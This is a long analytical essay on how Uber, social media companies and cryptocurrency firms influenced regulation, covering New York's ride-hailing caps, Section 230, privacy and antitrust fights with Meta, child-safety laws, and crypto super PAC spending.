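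The campaign probably explains why the mayor backed down when he did, but the case for his cap was also weak, because there was not yet credible evidence of the harm it was supposed to prevent. The city's study, published in January 2016, found that app services had mostly replaced yellow taxi trips and did not seem to be causing the extra congestion, according to Cuza (2016). It attributed the congestion to freight, construction and population growth.

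There is also a reasonable argument that the cap was bad policy. Taxi owners had donated heavily to de Blasio, and a limit on their competitors would have protected the value of their medallions. Riders had also clearly gained a great deal from Uber. The economist Peter Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2016 that in 2015 Uber's cheapest service gave riders in four large US cities, including New York, benefits worth $2.9 billion more than they paid. Some of the researchers worked for Uber, and the figure leaves out costs to drivers and other road users.

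Dropping the cap was therefore probably defensible on the evidence, even if the city did it because of Uber's pressure. A one-year limit would have been an easy way to keep the fleet small during the study. But the city would also have learned more slowly, as Callander's model predicts, because a city with 20,000 Ubers can't observe how 80,000 ride-hailing cars affect its traffic.

### New York adopts a cap in 2018

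Three years later, the council passed a stricter measure by 39 votes to 6, even though the industry was much larger. Under a simple version of the entrenchment argument, the city should have lost again. The 2018 vehicle and trip figures below come from *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018). The 2015 trip figure covers only Uber and is an average for January to June, from city data that the news site FiveThirtyEight published.

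| | Summer 2015 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing vehicles | 15,000 to 25,000 | About 80,000 |
| Ride-hailing trips per month | About 2.4 million | 17 million |
| Yellow taxis | More than 13,000 | Just under 14,000 |
| Limit | 1% growth during a yearlong study | No new licenses for a year, with exceptions |
| Outcome | Dropped for a four-month study | Adopted |

One reason for the change was better evidence. Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who had opposed the first cap, estimated in 2017 that app services had added 600 million miles of driving to the city's streets in three years. He now supported a limit. The council's speaker, Corey Johnson, said the council had made the wrong decision in 2015, according to Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018).

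Growth had also turned many drivers against the company. Riders benefit when more cars are available, but drivers spend longer waiting between fares. In a study for the commission, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich found that about 85% of app drivers earned less than a proposed minimum rate. A freeze on new cars would help everyone who already had one. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which organizes taxi and app drivers, counted six suicides among drivers in the months before the vote, and these deaths made drivers' debts and falling incomes a public issue.

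Taxi owners wanted the cap too. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) reports that the price of a medallion fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to $250,000 in 2016. This gave taxi owners and drivers, whose interests often conflict, a common cause. Uber was only partly responsible for medallion owners' debts. A New York Times investigation later found that lenders had driven up medallion prices with reckless loans.

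Uber campaigned against the cap again, and opponents argued that the apps served neighborhoods outside Manhattan that taxis neglected (Fox News, 2018). The change would not affect existing license holders, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018). Uber's riders therefore had less to fear this time, and people are much easier to mobilize against losing a service than against a limit on its growth.

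The commission may have mattered most. It already licensed every car, so it could impose the cap by refusing new applications. It also collected trip records from the companies, which Parrott and Reich used in their study. Derivatives regulators had neither advantage after 2000. When New York State legalized ride-hailing in the rest of the state in 2017, it left the city's system alone, so no law prevented the council from acting.

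The 2018 law was stricter than the 1% proposal and based on better information. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 147* (2018) let the commission regulate the number of licenses after the first year, and the same package set minimum pay for drivers. But the law froze the fleet at several times its 2015 size and removed no cars. The freeze also gained defenders, because existing licenses were worth more if the city issued no new ones. The commission extended the freeze in 2019. When the commission began licensing more electric cars in 2023, the Taxi Workers Alliance sued to stop it.

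### State laws that overruled cities

Most American cities could not have done what New York did. According to the LPE Project, California's utilities commission decided in 2013 that only the state would regulate Uber, and it created a new legal category for such companies with no limit on the number of vehicles. Other states followed with legislation. By 2018 ride-hailing companies had persuaded "the vast majority of states" to override local rules, according to *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the labor advocacy group NELP. Texas, Florida and Ohio barred cities from regulating the companies at all, OnLabor notes.

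Austin, Texas, is the clearest example of a city losing its option to regulate. In 2016 Uber and Lyft, its main competitor, spent more than $8 million on a local ballot measure to replace the city's fingerprint checks for drivers with looser rules. Voters rejected the measure, and both companies left. A year later the Texas legislature took over regulation of ride-hailing and did not require fingerprint checks, and both companies returned.

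*Who Governs What?*, a study of state and local ride-hailing rules through 2018, found that states preempted cities when the companies lobbied them, especially in the year after a city had acted. It also found that states were not responding to the arrival of the services or extending popular local rules statewide. State rules have a reasonable justification, because many trips cross city boundaries and a driver can't easily follow a different insurance rule in every suburb, but the timing suggests that this was not the main motive.

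Uber and Lyft also helped draft a model law in December 2014. Wen (2024), in *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*, compared it with 86 laws that 49 states later passed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.68. Raising the number of ride-hailing lobbyists from average to very high was associated with a 294% increase in similarity in states that held no public hearing, but only a 9% increase in states that held one. This suggests that the companies' influence depended partly on legislators having no other source of information, although states that held hearings may have been more skeptical to begin with, and shared wording can include harmless definitions. Lobbying by taxi companies made much less difference.

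Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) call the wider pattern "challenger capture" in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. A new company ignores the existing rules while its competitors must still follow them, then largely gets the separate rules it wants. They note that riders and drivers had no independent power in these fights and relied on Uber or its opponents to speak for them. Drivers gained less than riders from siding with Uber, so disputes about their employment rights moved to the courts.

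### Proposition 22

The largest of these disputes was in California. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance under ordinary employment law. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted a test that made it much harder to classify workers this way, and in 2019 the legislature wrote that test into law. The ride-hailing companies refused to reclassify their drivers and threatened to suspend service when a judge ordered them to comply.

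Uber and several other app companies also took the question to voters, drafting Proposition 22 to keep drivers as contractors with limited benefits (Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud, 2026). The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents, and sent messages to riders and drivers through their apps. The measure passed in November 2020 with almost 59% of the vote.

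Spending that much surely helped, but the companies had also outspent their opponents in Austin and lost. Many Californians valued cheap rides, and many drivers wanted to choose their own hours, so it's hard to separate the industry's influence from what voters would have preferred anyway.

A trial judge struck down California's Proposition 22 in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. It guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage from when they accept a ride until they complete it, but nothing for time spent waiting. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority in each house and only in ways consistent with its purpose. This comes close to permanently barring the legislature from changing it, although voters could still repeal it. In 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers a way to unionize while remaining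 contractors, as part of a deal that lowered the companies' insurance costs.

### Germany enforces the law it had

Before Uber arrived, Germany's taxi market resembled the American one, with local permits and limits on the number of cabs. In 2014, Uber began offering its low-cost service, which used drivers without commercial licenses. Taxi companies sued at once. A court in Hamburg issued an injunction within days of Uber's launch there, another court issued a nationwide one that September, and a ruling in March 2015 effectively banned the service.

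Thelen attributes the difference to speed and organization. National taxi associations treated each launch as part of one national fight, so Uber could not play cities off against each other. With few drivers, Uber could not offer the short waits and low fares that had won over American riders, so it had no large group of users to mobilize. The dispute also took place in court, where petitions have little influence. German regulators did not need new legislation, so delay, which usually works against regulators, helped them.

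This left riders with less choice. The head of Germany's competition authority had welcomed Uber, and the country's monopolies commission warned against defending outdated business models. Uber later expanded again by working with licensed hire-car companies. In 2021 Germany revised its passenger transport law to allow new app-based services, but kept the rule that hire cars must return to base between bookings.

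## Social media companies, privacy law and merger control

Most cities could have enforced taxi laws against Uber as it grew, but social media companies grew under a law that protected their business, which Congress had passed eight years before Facebook existed. That law was the first of three decisions that shaped what governments could later do about these companies. Congress also repeatedly failed to pass a federal privacy law, and regulators approved Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

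### Section 230, an early law with no end date

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had cleared a service that did not moderate, so companies now had a reason not to moderate. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a fix, which Congress enacted in 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Its protections do not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

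The House approved the Cox-Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4, mainly because it solved a real problem. Online services supported it, but their industry was so small that it could hardly have forced the amendment through. In 1996, about 40 million people worldwide used the internet, and advertisers in the United States spent roughly $267 million on it.

It soon became clear that Section 230 could leave victims without a remedy. Anonymous posts on AOL had falsely linked Kenneth Zeran to T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and he received death threats. He told AOL that the posts were fake, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the law protected the company anyway. Congress didn't try to narrow the law then, even though no large platform would have objected.

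Later attempts to narrow Section 230 faced companies that had built their whole business on its protection. Coate and Morris describe a similar situation, but here the sunk investment followed an early law rather than the absence of one. Congress has made only one major cut to Section 230, a 2018 law that removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. It passed by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, after the main internet trade group had won changes and dropped its opposition. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offense once, according to the Government Accountability Office.

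Some of the other failures were not the industry's doing. Many Republicans want platforms to remove less content, while many Democrats want them to remove more, so a majority that dislikes Section 230 doesn't agree on a replacement. The law also has defenders outside the large companies, including civil liberties groups and small websites that could not afford to fight a lawsuit over each comment.

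In 2024 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 at the end of 2025, hoping that a deadline would force the companies to negotiate. Congress did not adopt the proposal. If the original law had included an expiry date, the industry would have had to win a new vote to keep Section 230, though this might not have helped much. For example, Congress passed a three-year ban on certain internet taxes in 1998, kept renewing it, and made it permanent in 2016.

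Courts have done more than Congress to narrow Section 230. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the law provides a defense against liability, not immunity from being sued, which allowed thousands of cases against social media companies to continue. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, object that the law's main benefit was ending bad lawsuits as early as possible. If they are right, the ruling may hurt small sites more than Meta, which can pay for a long defense.

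### Federal privacy law

In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress for an online privacy law after finding that most commercial websites fell short of basic standards. Internet advertising in the United States was then a business of about $8 billion a year. The agency's next chair, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request in October 2001, saying it was too soon to conclude that workable legislation was possible. The industry agreed with him, but his argument for waiting did not depend on industry pressure. Security had also displaced privacy as a political concern a few weeks earlier.

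The case for acting was much stronger by March 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. The data covered up to 87 million users. California passed a broad privacy law that June, after the property developer Alastair Mactaggart gathered enough signatures to put a stricter one on the ballot. Other states followed, and 22 had privacy laws by mid-2026.

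Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when the American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the floor. A second bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024, when the committee canceled a meeting on it minutes before the start. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes a June 2026 hearing on the current Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act.

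| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws | Overrides most, with exceptions | Overrides most, with exceptions | Overrides all that relate to its provisions |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed after a two-year delay, with limits | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Limits on collecting data | What a service needs, plus listed purposes | What a service needs, plus listed purposes | What is reasonably necessary for purposes the company has disclosed |
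| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | House Republicans |

The table suggests that lawmakers are writing a late, weakened rule. Under the SECURE Data Act, a company could largely set its own limits by writing a longer privacy policy. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the committee that this was a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills. The Act would still give people in states with no such law new rights, such as the right to delete their data and to opt out of targeted advertising.

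Facebook reported spending about $0.2 million on federal lobbying in 2009. Its parent company, Meta, reported about $19 million in 2022 and $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject the company lobbied on, so they don't show how much went to privacy. Meta has said since 2019 that it wants a federal privacy law, and technology companies generally favor one that overrides state laws and keeps individuals from suing.

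The 2022 bill failed mostly for other reasons. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, would not bring it to a vote because it would have replaced parts of California's law with weaker protection. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. House Republican leaders and business groups objected to the 2024 bill because it let individuals sue, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination.

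California's early law had therefore gained defenders, who blocked a national law that would have protected people in other states. The industry wanted a federal law that would preempt state laws, and its critics wanted to keep the state laws, so Congress passed no federal law. This suits the companies where states have no privacy laws but costs them money elsewhere.

Industry influence is easier to see in some of the state laws. Reuters reported in 2021 that Virginia's law began as a draft from an Amazon lobbyist. But Texas used a 2009 law on biometric data, such as face scans, to win a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024. In 2025, Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion over several privacy claims. These settlements support Rinehart's point about existing tools, as long as Congress leaves them in place. Roll Call reports that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called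 the preemption in the SECURE Data Act "sweeping" and said it would invalidate state laws on subjects including wiretapping and children's online safety.

The bill is one of 49 federal privacy bills as of September 2026, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) by Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services.

The FTC has tried to do more with its existing authority. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it obtained a $5 billion privacy settlement from Facebook, which a court approved in 2020. In 2023 it proposed tightening the terms to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data. Meta is resisting, arguing that the agency can't reopen the settlement by itself. In November 2026 its lawyer was still arguing that the federal court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC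 Settlement*.

### Why Europe had a privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the same companies and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission proposed it in 2012, when Facebook already had more than 850 million users. It became law in 2016, despite lobbying so heavy that members of the European Parliament put forward nearly 4,000 amendments.

Part of the explanation is that the EU had passed a data protection directive in 1995. Every member state therefore already had a privacy regulator, and companies faced a choice between two regulatory systems rather than between regulation and none. The largest targets were also American. Of the items on Callander's list, Meta and Google had money to spend in Brussels but few employees among European voters.

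Enforcement has been slower than the law's text would lead one to expect. Ireland's regulator is responsible for most of the big technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and critics accused it for years of acting too slowly, though it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the regulation to help European businesses compete, so regulating early has not kept the EU from reconsidering its rules.

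### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion. The app was less than two years old, with 13 employees and no revenue. Facebook paid about $19 billion for WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases and let them proceed.

U.S. regulators probably let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 because nobody could show what a photo app with no revenue would become. Facebook's political power explains the decision less well, because it was still modest that year, when the company spent less than $4 million on federal lobbying, and because British regulators also cleared the deal. But Facebook had better information than its regulators. Emails that a House committee published in 2020 show Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, discussing in 2012 how buying a company like Instagram could neutralize a potential competitor. The European Commission, which cleared Facebook's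 purchase of WhatsApp, later fined the company €110 million for misleading it about whether Facebook could match users' accounts on the two services.

Under US merger law, the FTC can sue over a deal even if it did not object at the time, so the government legally kept the option to undo these purchases. In December 2020, the FTC and a coalition of 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed separate suits on the same day, both claiming that Facebook had bought its rivals to protect a monopoly.

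The states lost because they had waited. Under a doctrine called laches, courts can refuse an injunction if the plaintiff was not diligent and the delay harmed the defendant. Facebook had spent years investing in both apps. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in its *NY v. Facebook decision* that it knew of no case in which plaintiffs had waited so long to seek such a drastic remedy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), calling the suit "not only odd, but old". Laches does not normally apply to the federal government, but it can apply to states seeking antitrust injunctions because they rely on the same provision as private plaintiffs. *Old, Not Odd*, a law review article, argues that the ruling exposed the limits of state antitrust enforcement.

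The FTC's suit survived longer and reached trial in 2025, by which time the apps had changed. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta that November. His opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) shows how the delay affected the legal test.

The FTC had sued under a provision allowing it to seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read this to mean the agency had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of its position in 2012 or 2020. The FTC said Meta's apps competed with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe in a market for sharing with friends and family. But Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok,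 which had arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by 2025.

The case then depended on which apps counted as part of the market. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of users' time. With TikTok but not YouTube, the FTC's own expert estimated Meta's share at 54%, still below what courts usually require for a monopoly. Boasberg noted that his 2021 and 2022 rulings in the case had not even mentioned TikTok.

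So the government's option to break up Meta weakened even though no law was repealed, and politics had little to do with it. Meta's advertising revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024, but this growth was not the legal obstacle. Meta won because its share of a wider market was too small. If Boasberg is right about the market, competition from TikTok did much of what a breakup was supposed to do, and losing the power to order one now matters less. Waiting may still have left users and advertisers with worse choices for years before TikTok became popular, and nobody can know what Instagram would have done as an independent company. Boasberg did not decide whether the purchases had been anticompetitive.

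The FTC has appealed. Its brief of May 2026, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), says that no other court has required proof of a violation at the time of the decision. The Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief for 28 states and the District of Columbia, argues that courts should judge liability by the facts when the suit was filed and consider later changes only when choosing a remedy. It warns that defendants otherwise have a reason to drag cases out. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) challenges the ruling's analysis of the market.

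The states' argument about delay is persuasive, since no plaintiff controls how long a case takes to reach trial. In this case, though, the five years of litigation followed a wait of six to eight years, and the FTC lost several months because its first complaint did not adequately support its monopoly claim. Even winning on timing might not lead to a breakup, because the court would still consider today's market when choosing the remedy. The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

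The EU's Digital Markets Act lets regulators act without first defining a market or proving a monopoly. The Commission proposed it six days after the American suits, and it applies to companies above certain thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU and a market value of €75 billion. The Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent, which undoes a little of what Facebook gained by buying Instagram. Its rules took effect for Meta in March 2024, and in April 2025 the Commission fined the company €200 million for making Europeans choose between paying for its apps and accepting personalized ads. Meta agreed to offer a choice of less personalized ads from January 2026. The company kept all three apps, so the Act is a much weaker remedy than the FTC wanted, but it was in force before the American trial had finished.

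### Age limits, juries and Congress

Concern about child safety has done more than concern about privacy or competition to make regulation possible again. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does on average, so the evidence is much weaker than it was for cigarettes in 1964.

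Australia acted on that evidence anyway. In November 2024 its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill and despite objections from Meta, Google and X. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children out face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law took effect on December 10, 2025, and the country's online safety regulator reported the next month that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children got access another way. The law is stricter than anything national governments had seriously proposed when the platforms were small. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 only requires parental consent for collecting data from children under 13, and most platforms adopted 13 as their minimum age because of it.

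Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, which protects free speech and has been the main obstacle for American states trying to restrict minors' use of social media. Utah passed the first state law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts in 2023, and others followed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued repeatedly and persuaded judges to strike down laws in Arkansas and Ohio. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court allowed Florida to enforce a law that bars children under 14 from many platforms. The industry pays for these suits, but the free speech argument would be serious whoever made it.

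In 2026, juries began hearing cases about the design of social media apps. Plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling, hoping to avoid Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The sums are small for Meta, which has annual revenue above $160 billion, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

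Lawsuits are also forcing social media companies to disclose documents, as they did with tobacco companies. In July 2026 the highest local court in Washington, D.C., refused to cancel orders requiring Meta to disclose communications about its research on young users, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

Congress has shown that it can act against a platform with a very large following. In March 2024 TikTok used its app to urge Americans to call their representatives about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or withdraw it from the country. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to 0. Uber's method of mobilizing its users failed here, perhaps because legislators saw the calls as proof of the influence they were worried about. The bill became law within weeks, though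 President Trump put off enforcing it for a year while his administration arranged a sale. In 2025 Congress also required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request, a narrow rule that Meta supported.

A broader law has been harder to pass. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on that version. In June 2026 the House passed a different bill on children's safety and privacy. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators had already opposed this bill because they thought it did too little to hold companies accountable. Blumenthal called a revised House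 version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that the two chambers still disagreed over the duty of care more than four years after the original act was introduced.

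## Cryptocurrency firms and election spending

TikTok lost in Congress despite its millions of users. Cryptocurrency companies had a much smaller following, but within about two years they became one of the most feared lobbies in Washington. A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can trade without a bank, using a shared public ledger that records who owns what. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 17% of American adults said they had ever invested in, traded or used one, and 63% had little or no confidence that doing so was safe and reliable.

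The industry also had little political experience. Its first lobbying group, the Bitcoin Foundation, raised a few million dollars around 2013 and collapsed in scandal in 2015 (Fortune, 2024).

### The collapse of FTX

There was credible evidence of serious harm by 2022 at the latest. That May, investors lost about $40 billion when TerraUSD, a stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar, failed. In November the exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion missing, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm.

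The industry was then in a weak position. The market value of all cryptocurrencies had fallen from nearly $3 trillion to less than $1 trillion in a year. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had about 4,500 employees. The industry had only one item on Callander's list, money, and its public image was very poor.

FTX's failure was also sudden, visible and easy to trace, the kind of harm most likely to make a strict rule possible. Yet Congress passed no such rule, and the collapse hurt the bill that had the best chance. Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman had proposed giving the CFTC power over trading in tokens that are not securities. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, so after his arrest few senators wanted to be associated with it. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* reports that prosecutors also accused him of steering tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions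 to both parties to buy influence over crypto rules, though they later dropped that charge.

Regulators disagreed about whether they needed a new law. In October 2022 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main federal financial regulators, asked Congress for new powers over stablecoins and over tokens that are not securities. But Gary Gensler, the former CFTC chairman who now led the SEC, argued that most tokens were securities and that trading platforms were therefore already breaking the law by not registering. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase and Binance, the world's largest exchange. If Gensler was right, he didn't need Congress, where Republicans had just taken control of the House. But new leaders at the SEC could end this policy of suing under existing laws.

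The contrast with 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, is probably due mostly to who was hurt. Millions of people lost their jobs because of the 2008 crisis, and AIG needed a public rescue. FTX's losses fell on its own customers, most of them outside the United States, and the government did not bail it out. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried within a year under ordinary fraud law, which helped other companies present the affair as one man's crime. That defense was partly fair, since taking customers' money was already illegal. But regular inspections and separate custody of customers' assets would have made the theft harder, and the SEC wanted exchanges to register partly for that reason.

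Industry power does not explain why the first attempts to regulate cryptocurrency failed in 2022. Bankman-Fried had spent heavily on politics before FTX collapsed, but he supported the Senate bill that failed. The super PAC that later made the industry feared did not yet exist.

### Fairshake

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, registered on March 23, 2023, a day after Coinbase disclosed that the SEC was preparing to sue the company.

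Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*, a tracker of campaign money, lists $162 million in donations before the 2024 election. About 83% came from three sources: Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, including its partners. Coate and Morris expected firms to share the cost of lobbying more easily when there are few of them, as there were here. The SEC was suing Coinbase and Ripple. A defeat could have forced Coinbase to close or rebuild much of its American business, so Coinbase, like the firm in Coate and Morris's model, was spending to keep a business it had already built.

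Fairshake received $260 million in 2023 and 2024 and had $64 million of it left at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Election Commission's final figures (*PAC Table 3a*, 2025). Fairshake and two affiliates, one for each party, spent $133 million directly on races. The Republican affiliate spent $57.8 million and the Democratic one $34.5 million.

Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 of the network's advertisements from September and October 2024 and found that none mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the technology behind it. The advertisements dealt with inflation, immigration, health care and China. A political consultant told Axios that this is normal because an industry that enters a campaign wants its allies to win and does not need to persuade voters of its own goals. But this also made it hard for voters to tell what the advertiser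 wanted.

Fairshake's choice of targets was also unusual. In the Democratic primary for California's open Senate seat, it spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter, who had not taken any real position on crypto, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). Attacking a politician with no record on crypto makes more sense as a warning to others. The network's largest effort was in Ohio, where it spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake has since become a model for other industries, including AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI industry's super PACs.

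### What the industry gained

Gensler left the SEC on the day Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The next day the agency set up a task force on crypto rules, and in February it dropped the Coinbase case. It paused the Binance case that month and later dropped it.

In July 2025, two years and eight months after FTX's bankruptcy, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It passed the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122. Companies that issue stablecoins for payments must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term Treasury debt, for every dollar of tokens. They must also report on their reserves every month, and if a company fails, token holders must be repaid before other creditors. TerraUSD, which had no such reserves, could not have met these requirements.

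The industry's larger goal was a market-structure bill, which would decide which agency oversees which tokens and platforms. The House passed one, the Clarity Act, in 2025. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), it would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of it going to the much smaller CFTC. Critics saw this as a way to escape close supervision, but the industry denied it.

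| Subject | What regulators sought, 2021 to 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading platforms | Registration with the SEC as exchanges, brokers and clearing agencies | Main lawsuits dropped, no new federal law |
| Tokens that are not securities | A new law giving a federal regulator power over trading | None, though the Clarity Act would have given this to the CFTC |
| Stablecoins | Only insured banks may issue them | Other companies may issue them too, with full reserves and supervision |
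| Custody | Investment advisers must keep clients' crypto with approved custodians | SEC proposal withdrawn in 2025 |

In November 2021, a group of regulators proposed that only banks be allowed to issue stablecoins. The law that eventually passed is weaker, but it does require issuers to hold reserves, which no federal rule had done before. For exchanges, where FTX's customers lost their money, the regulators got almost nothing they had asked for.

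### Did the money do it?

Crypto companies spent money on the election and then got favorable policy. That order of events fits the popular account that they bought the election and the policy that followed. But several other things changed at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the spending was the cause.

In Ohio in 2024, Brown lost by 3.6 percentage points, or about 206,000 votes, while Trump won the state by 11. To have decided the race, Fairshake's $40 million would have had to switch about 103,000 votes from Brown to Moreno, at roughly $390 each. That is not impossible, but other groups were also spending heavily, and Brown already did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Ohio's move toward the Republicans is enough to explain his defeat.

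In 2026 Brown ran again, in a special election against Senator Jon Husted, and won even though crypto super PACs spent $64 million against him. The two elections differed in other ways, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats. But since Brown won in the same state despite more spending against him, national politics probably mattered more than the advertising in both years.

Porter's defeat is not good evidence either. She finished about 16 points behind second place, a large gap for one group's advertising to explain. Some of the network's other victories had more than one likely cause. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 congressional races it entered in 2024 also drew money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, or from its employees or super PAC. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.9 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, starting a month before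 Fairshake, which spent $2.1 million. People familiar with Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it followed AIPAC into races it expected to win. Fairshake denied this. Some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates.

Fairshake's win rate is even less informative. It claimed 91% in 2024 and about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the 2026 races by how close they were. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. Tracker figures in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) show that 26 seats each drew about $150,000, the kind of payment that rewards allies who would have won anyway.

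The money may have worked mainly by frightening legislators. A politician who believes that one vote could bring $10 million in attack ads may give way even if the belief is wrong. Mueller quotes a crypto advocate who said the aim was to build "this kind of mystique". Such fear would not appear in election results, and it is hard to measure because legislators have good reason to deny it.

Voting records in Congress partly support this idea. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act. The network had spent about $20 million supporting the campaigns of two of them, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. But 71 House Democrats had already voted for an earlier market-structure bill in May 2024, before most of the network's spending. Some of them may have been thinking of Porter, who had lost two months earlier. Others probably wanted clear rules for a business that would exist anyway,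 or thought dollar stablecoins would increase demand for US government debt.

### The president, the courts and the voters

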